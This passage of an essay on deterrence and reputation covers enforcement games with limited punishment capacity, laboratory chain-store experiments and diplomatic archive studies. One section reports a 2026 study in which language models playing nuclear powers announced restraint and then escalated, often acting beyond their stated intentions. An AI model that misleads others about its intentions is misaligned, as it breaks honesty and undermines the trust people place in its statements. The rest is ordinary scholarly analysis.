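| 2 | 50% | 50 | −20 |
| 3 | 33% | 33 | −3 |
| 4 | 25% | 25 | +5 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | +20 |

A firm will comply if it expects all the others to, because it would lose 70 by violating alone, but it will violate if it expects at least three others to, because violation pays once there are four violators. Universal compliance and universal violation are therefore both stable, even though the regulator is equally determined to punish in both cases.

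With only three firms, universal violation would not be stable, because each firm would expect to lose 33 for a gain of 30. Adding challengers makes mass violation possible, whereas adding entrants to the chain-store game made deterrence stronger. If the regulator chooses whom to punish at random, then at this penalty it must be able to punish more than 30 per cent (the gain divided by the penalty) of the firms to rule out mass violation. That means four punishments for ten firms and 31 for a hundred. The regulator could instead raise the penalty, but with one punishment per period it would have to exceed 300 for ten firms and 3,000 for a hundred, which may be more than a firm can pay.

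Extra capacity to punish can reduce the amount of punishment. A regulator that could punish four of the ten firms would face no violations and punish nobody, while one that can punish only one may face ten violations and punish one firm in every period. Kleiman and Kilmer concluded that when offenders are deterrable enough, a higher chance of punishment can "tip" a population from the high-violation equilibrium to the low one. A temporary increase in capacity may be enough, because once all ten firms comply, each would still expect certain punishment if it violated alone. A regulator could therefore borrow staff until all ten complied and then send them back.

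The timing of decisions also matters. Suppose the ten firms decide in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did, and the regulator acts only after the last. If the first firm violates, the second can see that enough firms remain to make violation profitable, so it violates too, and so do the rest. The first firm foresees this and violates, so mass violation is the only outcome if the firms are rational. In Kleiman's own example, Al and Bob each face a compliance cost of $10 and a penalty of $15, but only one punishment is available. Al moves first and breaks the rule because he can predict that Bob will follow.

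### Announcing who comes first

The regulator can escape this trap without any extra capacity. Suppose it numbers the ten firms and announces that it will always punish the violator with the lowest number. Firm 1 is now certain to be punished if it violates, whatever the others do, so it complies. Firm 2 can predict this and knows that it would be the lowest-numbered violator, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining firm, so nobody violates and the regulator never uses its one punishment. Kleiman pointed out that in theory the ranking works for any number of potential offenders, as long as each is unwilling to go first.

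Firm 1 complies only if it believes that the chance that the regulator detects a violation, multiplied by the chance that the regulator then punishes it, exceeds 30 per cent. If Firm 1 puts each chance at 50 per cent, the product is only 25 per cent, so it violates. The firms behind it in the chain then face an even lower risk of punishment.

Each later firm must also be confident that all the firms ahead of it will comply. Suppose every firm has a 10 per cent chance of violating anyway, because it missed the announcement, misunderstood it or made a mistake. The regulator will punish Firm 10 only if all nine firms ahead of it comply, which has a probability of 39 per cent. Firm 10 still complies, because by violating it would gain 30 but expect to lose 39. If the chance of such a violation is 20 per cent, Firm 7 would expect to lose only 26, so it violates. Firms 8, 9 and 10 then know that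 a firm ahead of them will violate, so they violate too. The scheme therefore needs something close to common knowledge of the order.

Shorter lists are more robust. If the regulator threatens only three firms, each expects to lose at least 33 even if all three violate, so all three comply without being ranked. The regulator can then add the next three. Kleiman called this dynamic concentration, and Kleiman and Kilmer found that it can tip a population into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement, especially when warnings come first. Kleiman's earlier report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, also stressed telling offenders exactly what the authorities will not tolerate. He cited a probation programme and a crackdown on a local drug market as signs that the principle could work in practice.

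Economists have tried announcing an order of enforcement to taxpayers. In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon showed that if everyone responds rationally and without delay, ranking taxpayers makes high compliance the only possible outcome. They expected real people to respond less neatly. An earlier version of the work, *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021), tested whether telling people how far others are complying helps. In theory, this information makes no difference in equilibrium when the group is large. In the laboratory, players settled into an equilibrium faster when they received it individually. A regulator that publishes each firm's compliance may therefore speed up a process that would be slow, or stall, if firms had to reason it out alone.

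In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) tested the method in a district of Lima. They ranked property taxpayers by expected revenue per unit of collection capacity, and the district sent threats in small batches. When people paid, it used the freed capacity for the next batch. The experiment covered 13,432 taxpayers. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimate that the method would raise revenue by roughly 10 per cent with the same number of collection actions. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than a jump from general violation to general compliance. A tax office also has an easier task than most regulators, since it already knows who owes what.

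Authorities can set an order of punishment without naming anyone. Lemos and Stein, two legal scholars, proposed that they punish only the worst violators at any given time. Each offender then cuts back to avoid standing out, which leaves someone else as the worst, and the result is a "cascaded retreat." The method requires authorities to measure how serious each violation is, and firms can infer from it that a violation slightly smaller than their rivals' is safe for now.

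### Whether the deterrer would use its last punishment

Kleiman's regulator gets a new punishment each round, so it loses little by using one. Other deterrers cannot replace what they use, such as a sanction that works only once or the political support for a single confrontation. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models a government facing activists who decide one at a time whether to join a movement. The government can punish only a limited number of people in total, and it picks at random among those who have already joined.

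A government that can punish only one person may not want to punish the first offender, because everyone else could then offend safely. With the same gain of 30 and penalty of 100, a government that can react before the next person decides can let two offenders go. A third would still face a one-in-three chance of losing 100, an expected loss of about 33. If the third offended anyway, the government would have to punish someone, because a fourth would expect to lose only 25, less than the gain. The third person can foresee this and holds back. By Jehiel and Leduc's formula, at most two people offend.

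Halving the penalty to 50 lowers that limit to zero. If the government let one offender go, a second would expect to lose only 25 and would join. The government would therefore have to punish the first offender immediately, so nobody wants to be first. A very severe penalty can be less credible because the deterrer has less need to use it right away. Jehiel and Leduc compared this to threatening a nuclear strike over a small offence.

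The government's speed also matters in their model. If it reacts slowly, many people join before it can act, and each faces a small chance of punishment. If it reacts quickly and the movement is worth joining only when it has many members, the ability to punish one person can deter everyone, because nobody wants to join a movement that will stop at two members. The need for many members fits protests better than AI development, since a developer that releases a forbidden model may gain most when no rival does the same.

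A government that can identify offenders and bind itself to punish the first one can deter everyone with any budget above zero, and it no longer has to react faster than the challengers move. But this result fails if some challengers do not fear punishment. Suppose three of the ten will go ahead regardless and the government cannot tell which. It must punish each of them, or the others will pretend to be equally fearless. If it has only three punishments, the fearless three use them up and the other seven join, so it needs at least four. If it could recognise the fearless three, it could leave them alone and deter the rest with one punishment. Jehiel and Leduc concluded that the government would gain more from recognising such people than from a bigger budget. Likewise, a regulator that numbers its firms should not put a defiant firm first, because that firm would use up the only punishment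 in every period.

Waiting to punish can also undermine deterrence. In a later model of protest, Leduc (2026) found that a government has reason to delay repression as long as the threat of it still dissuades people. If activists cannot see exactly how many have joined, the government may delay further to hide the movement's size. Participation can then grow until punishment no longer dissuades anyone.

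### Do more challengers make a bluff easier to call?

The more challengers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will test the threat. If each of 20 challengers independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A deterrer that then backs down reveals its weakness to everyone watching, and in the Kreps–Wilson model its reputation never recovers. Even a deterrer that was never bluffing can run out of capacity to punish if several tests come close together.

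Bluffing may be even harder if the challengers keep coming back. The research seminar abstract *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports that several long-lived opponents can severely limit even a very patient player's ability to build a reputation.

However, a test exposes a bluff only if the deterrer backs down, and the deterrer has more to lose by backing down in front of 20 challengers than in front of one. If a lone challenger has a 5 per cent chance of testing the deterrer, and the deterrer would certainly give way, its chance of exposure is 5 per cent. With 20 challengers, the chance of at least one test is 64 per cent, but the deterrer is less likely to be exposed at the first test than in the lone-challenger case if it would give way less than about 8 per cent of the time. The weak incumbent in the Kreps–Wilson example meets this condition, since it never gives way while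 eight or more entrants remain.

The 64 per cent figure also depends on challengers ignoring one another, but each would prefer that someone else take the risk. Suppose a tester loses 1 unit by testing the threat, while every challenger, including the tester, gains an expected 2 units because the test may show that the threat is empty. A lone challenger would always test. If n challengers all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody tests is (1/2) raised to the power n/(n − 1). The chance of at least one test is therefore 75 per cent with two challengers and 52 per cent with 20. In the group of 20, each challenger tests less than 4 per cent of the time. This problem, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma, is weaker if the tester keeps most of the benefit, as a developer might by reaching the market first, or if one firm has so little to lose that the others can wait for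 it to act.

Challengers who would be safe if they acted together may also fail to do so. *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (2024) models a regime that faces repeated attempts at revolt by many people, each involved only briefly. The regime can take steps that make coordination harder but lower its own payoff. It can take them only after a revolt has failed, so it might be tempted not to. The regime's concern for its reputation and the differences in people's private beliefs together leave only its best payoff in equilibrium, though neither settles the outcome alone. Many challengers are therefore less dangerous to a deterrer when they are unsure of one another.

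In theory, then, having more challengers can make a bluff either harder or easier to call. More challengers make it harder when they come one by one, see the record and face a deterrer able to fight whoever comes next. They make it easier when they can move together and the deterrer can punish only a few of them and has no credible order for doing so. The regulator may then fully intend to punish any one of the ten firms, yet be unable to punish them all. A firm acting alone cannot expose this weakness, because the regulator would punish it and the other nine would learn only that the regulator can punish one.

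## Laboratory games

Since the 1980s, economists have paid people to play games like Kreps and Wilson's. Unlike a historian, an experimenter can decide what each player earns, let everyone see the record of past play, and tell the players how likely the incumbent is to be strong. The games test whether weak players bluff when bluffing should earn them more, and whether other players believe them.

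### Borrowers who repay for the sake of the next loan

An early test concerned trust instead of threats, but the reasoning is the same. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a lending game over eight periods. In each period, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay it. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but a small share, which the experimenters controlled, earn more by repaying. In equilibrium, the other borrowers also repay early on so that lenders keep lending, then default more and more often towards the end. A weak incumbent similarly fights early entrants and gives way to later ones.

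After many rounds of practice, people played roughly this way, except that borrowers repaid more often than they should have, and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt showed that this was rational if lenders privately suspected that some borrowers would repay even when it cost them money. They called this extra suspicion a "homemade" prior and estimated it at 17 per cent. Their result partly answers the complaint that a theorist can get any outcome by picking the right small doubt, because the players brought their own doubt and the experimenters estimated its size.

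But Camerer and Weigelt inferred the 17 per cent from the behaviour it was meant to explain, so it needed a separate check. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a version of the game with the same parameters and got much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. A homemade prior could not explain this, and their own data implied a prior of a different size. The model therefore described play well under one set of payoffs but failed to predict the effect of changing them, which is what a government needs to predict when it is thinking of raising a penalty.

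Equilibrium predictions about how payoffs affect behavior can be very counterintuitive. In the Kreps–Wilson game, an indifferent entrant stays out with probability 1/a, where a is the value to the incumbent of deterring an entrant relative to its loss from a fight. The entrant should therefore enter more often when a is higher.

### Price wars for points

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran the chain-store game itself, with one incumbent facing eight entrants in turn. A weak incumbent earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 if it gave way and 70 if it fought. Compared with giving way, it therefore lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 when an entrant stayed out. The ratio of that gain to that loss, *a*, is about 1.56, close to Selten's 1.5.

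Weak incumbents often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no strong incumbents for them to imitate. Selten's induction implies that nobody should ever fight in that case, so the result supports his hunch that sensible people would ignore the induction.

It may also mean that players suspected some of the others of liking a fight. In a later experiment with the same payoffs, weak incumbents fought 8 per cent of the time even when the game had only one round and they had no reputation to build, which gives a rough idea of how common such people are. Some of those choices were probably mistakes. But in the Kreps–Wilson model with Selten's payoffs, if entrants believe there is an 8 per cent chance that the incumbent likes to fight, the first five of eight stay out.

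Jung and colleagues nevertheless rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions. For example, weak incumbents kept fighting for longer than predicted. Among inexperienced weak incumbents who had not yet given way, half fought the seventh entrant, when only one more was left to deter.

Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) objected that the players had so few options that the results say little about real markets. In a classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues with a richer market, incumbents only sometimes ended up with a monopoly, and Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that economists still lacked a design that reliably produces predatory pricing. Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting Unicorns?*, later found that the threat of price cuts did discourage entry, but their incumbent faced a single potential entrant, so no other challengers were watching. The objection about limited options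 is weaker for regulators than for shops, because withdrawing a licence is close to a yes-or-no choice, whereas a shop can set any price.

### Four challengers or eight

In theory, an incumbent has more reason to fight when more entrants are still to come. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested this at Princeton University by giving some incumbents four entrants and others eight. They used Jung and colleagues' payoffs and told entrants that one incumbent in three was strong. Each entrant saw how the incumbent had treated earlier entrants. The players played the full sequence four times and earned $18 to $30 for just under an hour.

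With four entrants, about 36 per cent (1 − 1/a) should enter in each period until the incumbent gives way. With eight entrants, the first three should stay out.

| | In equilibrium | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First of four entrants | enters about 36% of the time | entered more than 80% of the time |
| First of eight entrants | never enters | entered about as often as the first of four |
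| Weak incumbent facing the first of four | sometimes fights | gave way more often than not |
| Weak incumbent facing the first of eight | always fights | gave way more often than not, and fought less than with four entrants (by 24 percentage points) |
| Weak incumbent near the end | fights less and less | kept fighting until the next-to-last entrant |

Fighting deterred later entrants. From the third period on, entrants tended to stay out if the incumbent had never given way and were significantly more likely to enter if it had. Weak incumbents who fought the first entrant earned less in that period and more in the later ones, whether they faced four entrants or eight.

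But doubling the number of challengers from four to eight did not make incumbents more willing to fight. One possible reason is that fighting once reduced an incumbent's payoff by 90, while keeping out just one later entrant raised it by 140. A player who reasoned this way, without working out the equilibrium, would have seen a good case for fighting in both versions. The result is evidence against the idea that people fight harder simply because more challengers are watching, though it is a weak guide to what they would do with a hundred.

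Players also varied widely around these averages. Nearly half of those in the weak role never tried to build a reputation. One of them advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Others fought almost every time. Practice helped somewhat, but even in the fourth run, weak incumbents facing eight entrants gave way to the first entrant about half the time.

The players who never bluffed made bluffing more effective for those who did. In equilibrium with eight entrants, every weak incumbent fights the first three, so watchers learn nothing from an early fight. If half of the weak incumbents instead give way to the first entrant, a fight should raise watchers' estimate of the chance that the incumbent is strong from one third to one half. Entrants also have a reason to test the incumbent early, because many incumbents will give way.

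Entrants may have had other motives for entering early. An entrant who stayed out earned 95 points while the incumbent earned 300, and some players complained that the game favoured incumbents. Tingley and Walter suggested that entrants might have entered to narrow that gap, or to help later entrants by exposing a weak incumbent. Risk aversion cannot explain the early challenges, since it would have kept entrants out.

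Watchers may not reason about hidden types. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests a simpler account using 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-period games. In this account, short-term players learn from experience, and some long-term players realize this and "teach" them by acting tough or honest. It fitted the data modestly better than a rival model. If this account is right, a deterrer cannot rely much on watchers' ability to deduce what will happen. The numbered list of ten firms in the last section works only if Firm 10 can reason through what the other nine will do. People who learn mainly from experience may need to see a punishment or two first.

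None of these entry games shows what happens when several challengers act together and the deterrer can punish only one. The laboratory study of tax enforcement in the last section comes closer, but it examined how people coordinate, not what they infer about a deterrer's resolve.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used AI language models as players instead of students. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of imaginary nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Each model saw what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, so it could judge whether the opponent kept its word. The side that took the more drastic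 action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

The models constantly referred to these records in their written reasoning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents believed it and advanced, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, partly by escalating late against opponents who had come to expect restraint. In one of them, Gemini pointed to GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had read GPT-5.2's record correctly, but that record was a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 would act close to the deadline.

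Payne also argued that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and had finished the game by the seventh. This was only one game, and the other two self-play games do not support a general rule. GPT-5.2 and its copy also rated each other as credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini and its copy, which did not trust each other, crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn. Claude's reputation for keeping its word was also only partly deserved. Across the tournament, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of force, but at higher levels, in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, it went further than it had announced.

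Opponents de-escalated about equally often whether or not the model threatening them had a record of carrying out its threats. GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude issued 34 and followed through more reliably. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. It is impossible to tell whether either model's threats had any effect without knowing how often opponents would have de-escalated anyway.

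A more basic problem with using the simulation as evidence about governments is that some of the models' instructions presented Schelling's view as fact. In one scenario, weakness would set off "a cascade of defections" among allies, and in another, backing down would bring challenges around the world. When Claude justified a nuclear campaign by writing that every rival worldwide would notice a retreat, it was largely repeating its instructions. The game also contained no other rivals, so it could not show whether retreating from one challenger encourages another.

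The scoring also penalized restraint, and no model ever chose one of the eight concessions on the list. Governments do make concessions, as Britain did to the United States around 1900. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His results are more useful as a warning to officials who might ask such models for advice, because GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it had a deadline.

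### From small stakes to large ones

The experiments with people are good evidence that Schelling's mechanism can work. Many players accepted a loss to look tough, and watchers who saw someone give way challenged that person more often. Nobody had to tell participants that commitments were interdependent, but the rules made this easy to see because each incumbent kept the same type throughout and every watcher saw the whole record.

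These games cannot show how large the effect is among states or firms. At Tingley and Walter's exchange rate of $2 for 4,000 points, a fight cost a weak incumbent 4.5 cents and a deterred entrant was worth 7 cents. The experimenters chose those amounts and the share of strong incumbents, and different choices would have produced different amounts of fighting and entry. Tingley and Walter warned that student players are very different from heads of state, though they added that getting into Princeton is also highly competitive and that leaders probably differ in strategic skill, as their students did. A regulator deciding whether to prosecute one firm does not know what share of the other firms think it is strong, and those firms may never learn how the case ended.

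## Diplomatic archives: did leaders judge rivals by past behaviour?

Entrants in the laboratory games knew the incumbent's record and little else about it. A foreign minister judging a rival's threat also has reports on the rival's army, finances and politics, and may ignore how the rival behaved before. The political scientists Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press studied what leaders and their advisers said about rivals, and found few signs that they relied on past behaviour.

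### Soviet lessons from American defeats

Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) covers 1965 to 1990, when the United States lost the Vietnam War and several governments it had backed in the Third World fell. American officials had feared that one such defeat would lead to others. The domino theory, as *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence* describes it, held that the whole region would have turned communist at once if the United States had stayed out of Vietnam. Hopf searched Soviet speeches and articles for the lessons Soviet leaders drew from American conduct in the Third World, and reported that they inferred nothing from it about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

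Published statements are weak evidence of private beliefs. But Soviet propagandists had good reason to advertise American weakness, so the fact that they did not claim the United States was also weak in Europe suggests that the Soviets did not believe it was.

Hopf tested the broadest inference in Schelling's argument, that American conduct in a place like Vietnam would shape Soviet expectations about Berlin. A Soviet leader could conclude that Americans would not fight indefinitely for a poor and distant country and still expect them to fight for West Germany. The eleven AI developers in the earlier licensing example are watching a case much closer to their own, because the same government would apply the same rule to them. Hopf's result is strong evidence against fighting in Vietnam to protect Berlin, but it is little guide to what those developers would learn.

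### Why a retreat might not look like weakness

Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offers a psychological reason why retreats might do little harm. In his theory, a reputation forms only when watchers attribute a state's behaviour to its character and use that to predict what it will do next. If they attribute the behaviour to circumstances, such as a bad harvest or an army in the wrong place, they have no reason to expect it again once circumstances change.

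Mercer argued that people tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to the other side's character and welcome behaviour to its circumstances. Adversaries and allies should therefore draw different conclusions from the same event.

| Watcher | What the deterrer does | Watcher's explanation | Reputation that can form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | stands firm (unwelcome) | character | for resolve |
| Adversary | backs down (welcome) | circumstances | none |
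| Ally | stands firm (welcome) | circumstances | none |
| Ally | backs down (unwelcome) | character | for weakness |

Mercer thought it futile to fight for a reputation, because on this view a government cannot lose its reputation with adversaries by backing down or earn one with allies by fighting.

Mercer tested his theory on crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908–09. In the Bosnian crisis, Russia gave way to Austria-Hungary and Germany. If Mercer's theory was right, officials in Vienna and Berlin would have attributed this to circumstances, such as the state of an army that Japan had beaten a few years earlier, and would not have expected Russia to yield next time. He concluded that leaders did explain their adversaries' retreats by circumstances, so reputations for weakness did not form between them.

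Dale Copeland, another political scientist, questioned how Mercer decided who counts as "the other", a problem set out in *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*. Members of a long-standing alliance may think of themselves as one team, and people explain their own team's behaviour generously. An ally that stands firm could then earn a reputation for resolve after all. The same problem arises with competing firms. If a regulator lets one AI developer off, a rival developer may welcome the leniency or resent the advantage it gives a competitor, and Mercer's theory makes opposite predictions in the two cases.

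Explaining a rival's behaviour by its circumstances can also help predict what it will do in the next crisis. An Austrian official who thought Russia had yielded because its army was weak could expect it to yield again as long as the army stayed weak. Mercer would not call this expectation a reputation, but it could encourage a second challenge as much as a reputation could.

### The current calculus

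In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press argued, without relying on psychology, that leaders treat each crisis as if it were unique. They judge a threat by whether the rival has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He called this the *current calculus* and contrasted it with what he called Past Actions theory, in which leaders judge a threat by whether the rival has kept its earlier commitments.

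The two theories often make the same prediction, since a strong state with a great deal at stake usually has a record of standing firm. Press therefore needed crises in which their predictions differed. If a state keeps backing down while its army grows, Past Actions theory predicts that others will believe its threats less, and the current calculus predicts that they will believe them more. He then read government records to see how far leaders believed a threat and what reasons they gave.

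He studied how German leaders judged Britain and France in 1938–39, how American and British leaders judged the Soviet Union over Berlin in 1958–61, and how American leaders judged it during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to *Selling Schelling Short*, he found that leaders never referred to an adversary's past behaviour when deciding whether to believe its present threat.

### Germany's view of Britain and France, 1938–39

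In September 1938 Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. France had a treaty with the Czechs, and Britain would probably have followed France into a war.

Neither Britain nor France had a record that would frighten Hitler. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Britain supported sanctions but not the measures that might have worked, such as an oil embargo or closing the Suez Canal, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Hitler sent a handful of troops into the Rhineland in 1936, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and took over Austria in March 1938. Britain and France did not use force either time. Past Actions theory therefore predicts that German leaders would have dismissed British and French threats over Czechoslovakia.

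Many German generals took the danger very seriously. According to an account of the crisis published by the International Churchill Society, they feared the 30 to 40 Czech divisions deploying on Germany's eastern frontier, the French forces that outnumbered the defenders in the west by nearly eight to one, and the possibility that Soviet aircraft would fly from Czech airfields. After Germany's defeat, Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, said that he and others had prepared to overthrow Hitler because they believed he was leading Germans to "certain disaster". By then Halder had good reason to present himself as an opponent of Hitler. But the troop numbers don't depend on his word, and they were grounds for fearing an Allied threat.

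At Munich on 29 September 1938, Britain and France accepted terms that, according to *The Munich Analogy*, differed little from Hitler's ultimatum of a week earlier. Within a year Germany had occupied the Czech lands and signed a pact with the Soviet Union, so the Allies had lost both the Czech divisions and any hope of Soviet help. Hitler expected to get away with attacking Poland. Press (2004) argued in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders had believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

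The strongest evidence against Press comes from Hitler, who remarked in 1939, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich." The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* gives Press's answer that Hitler and his generals based much of their reasoning on the military balance. That is plausible, but the events of 1939 cannot confirm it, because the Allies by then had both a worse record and a weaker position, so the two theories make the same prediction. The fears of 1938 are better evidence for Press, because the record and the balance of forces then supported opposite predictions.

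Munich also shows that backing down can invite another challenge without changing anyone's opinion of the deterrer's resolve. Britain and France gave away the border defences of Czechoslovakia, whose army was useful to them. This would have made Hitler's next step easier even if he had concluded nothing about their resolve.

Neither way of judging served him well. Britain and France declared war over Poland despite their record and despite the worse military balance.

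### Berlin and Cuba

In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. If they stayed, he would give East Germany control of their access routes to the city. The deadline passed and he did nothing. He set another in June 1961, let East Germany build the Berlin Wall, and dropped the deadline that October.

Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, which preceded his book, used American and British archives to trace how officials judged the Soviet threats over Berlin. Past Actions theory predicts that officials would take each threat less seriously than the last. Press found instead that Soviet credibility grew between 1958 and 1962, as the current calculus predicts for a state whose nuclear forces were growing. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and his advisers worried that the Soviets would move against Berlin if the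 United States attacked the missiles in Cuba, even though Khrushchev had twice let his Berlin deadlines lapse.

This result is a bigger problem for Schelling's defenders than Hopf's. Mitton defended Schelling by arguing that reputation counts most between the same two opponents in a continuing contest. The Berlin deadlines were only a few years apart and involved the same opponents and the same city, so it is hard to see where past behaviour would count if it did not count there.

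Two things weaken the result. Khrushchev let his first deadline lapse during negotiations over Berlin, so officials may have regarded this as a postponement rather than a retreat. The growth of Soviet power could also have hidden a loss of reputation. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger Soviet forces alone would have raised officials' estimate of the chance of an attack on Berlin from 20 to 50 per cent, and that the lapsed deadlines lowered it by 10 points. The estimate would still have doubled to 40 per cent, and a historian would see Soviet credibility growing despite the retreats. Press's evidence shows that power outweighed the Soviet record, but not that the record had no effect.

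### Whether a crisis is the right place to look

All of Press's cases are crises, and a crisis begins only if a challenger thinks it might succeed. When a deterrer's reputation puts a challenger off, there is no crisis for a historian to study. Political scientists call this a selection effect, and James Fearon prominently raised it as an objection to studies of this kind.

Suppose 100 governments consider challenging each of two countries that differ only in their records. Five challenge the country that has always stood firm, and 30 challenge the one that has often backed down. In all 35 crises, the challengers count troops and read the latest diplomatic cables because these give them new information, whereas they have known the country's record for years. A historian who read the files from every crisis might therefore find no mention of either country's past, even though the better record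 would have prevented 25 crises.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo made this argument in War on the Rocks. They distinguished general deterrence, which prevents crises, from immediate deterrence, which makes a challenger back down once a crisis has begun. They expected reputation to matter mainly for general deterrence. Its effect is also harder to see within a crisis because challengers adjust their demands. A challenger may demand a province from a country it thinks is weak and only a fishing agreement from one it thinks is strong, and succeed equally often with both.

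Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give the example of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Nicanor Costa Méndez, the Argentine foreign minister, pointed to a series of British retreats, including Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia, where Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. He concluded that Britain would negotiate over the islands. After the invasion the Argentines discovered that the British did not think of the Falklands as just another colony, and Britain sent a fleet. A historian who read only the files from the invasion onward would have missed the reasoning that led to it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that with a firmer British record Argentina might never have invaded. That is a guess, but the case shows a government learning from how a deterrer had treated others. Such evidence matters more for a deterrer with many challengers than anything in the Berlin files.

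Press has a partial defence because, in a summary quoted by Dartmouth, he claimed only that power and interests drive a country's credibility "at least during crises". But he also wrote that countries which fought wars to build a reputation had wasted money and thousands of lives. His evidence about crises isn't enough to support that conclusion. If a reputation prevents some crises, a war to protect it might be worth fighting, even if nobody mentions the reputation during a crisis.

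### Interests that leaders infer from the record

Press treats reputation and interests as rival explanations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied that leaders often use a rival's reputation to estimate its interests. A government cannot see directly how much a rival cares about an island or how many casualties it would accept, so it looks at what the rival did before. Kreps and Wilson's entrants do the same when they use past price wars to judge whether the incumbent prefers to fight. An adviser who has learned from past behaviour that a rival cares little about its colonies may later write only that the rival's interests there are weak, and a historian would count the memo as evidence for the current calculus.

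Press accepted that if leaders used a rival's history to judge its interests, this would show that reputation matters. His critics object that he looked mostly for explicit references to past crises, so he was likely to miss this kind of reasoning. The objection is somewhat persuasive for Germany in the 1930s, but less so for Berlin. If American officials had used Khrushchev's lapsed deadlines to judge how much he cared about the city, they should have lowered their estimate of his interest and found his next threat less credible, unless his growing power more than offset this.

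The same American and British officials wrote constantly about their own countries' reputations, which were just as familiar to them as their rivals' past behaviour. It therefore seems unlikely that they left out their rivals' behaviour only because everyone already knew about it, although leaders do leave obvious things unsaid.

### The exchange in War on the Rocks

The argument reached a wider audience in autumn 2016, a year after Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo published a statistical study finding that states that backed down faced more challenges. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain opened the exchange in War on the Rocks with figures on American *compellence*, the use of threats to make a state change what it is doing. She found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out its threat whenever a target in a crisis refused to give way. Yet targets gave way in 55 per cent of the Cold War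 crises and only 25 per cent of the later ones. If carrying out threats were enough to make later threats work, American threats should have become more effective.

Her figures refute the claim that a perfect record of carrying out threats is enough. The United States broke no threats in the crises she counted, so the figures cannot show that breaking one does no harm.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answered with the selection argument and the example of Saddam Hussein. He had recalled how quickly the United States left Lebanon after American marines were killed there in 1983. His belief that Americans would not accept heavy losses to remove him grew stronger when they chose not to march on Baghdad in 1991, withdrew from Somalia and acted cautiously over Kosovo in 1999.

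Pfundstein Chamberlain replied in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that she had tested only a narrow claim, that the United States must carry out every threat today to be believed tomorrow. She agreed that nobody would take American demands seriously if the country never followed through. She also divided resolve into willingness to start military action, to bear losses, and to inflict violence. She argued that in Libya in 2011 the United States was very willing to start but unwilling to bear heavy losses or inflict much violence, and that weak states resist American threats because they expect it to act the same way again.

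The two sides are therefore closer than either admitted. Saddam expected an attack but, judging by the American record, doubted that the attackers would bear heavy losses. What mattered to him was the American reputation for bearing losses, which the United States could not improve by launching more air strikes. A regulator can have a similar problem if it opens a case against every offender but settles for a small penalty whenever a case becomes expensive. Firms may then be certain that the regulator will act but still not fear it.

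Neither side could settle what Vladimir Putin had learned from Obama's decision not to bomb Syria. Pfundstein Chamberlain quoted Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of a Russian foreign-policy journal, who said the decision had nothing to do with the invasion of Ukraine. Lukyanov was well informed, but he was not the one who decided to invade, and the records that might show how Putin did so are closed.

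### Leaders who guard their own record and ignore their rivals'

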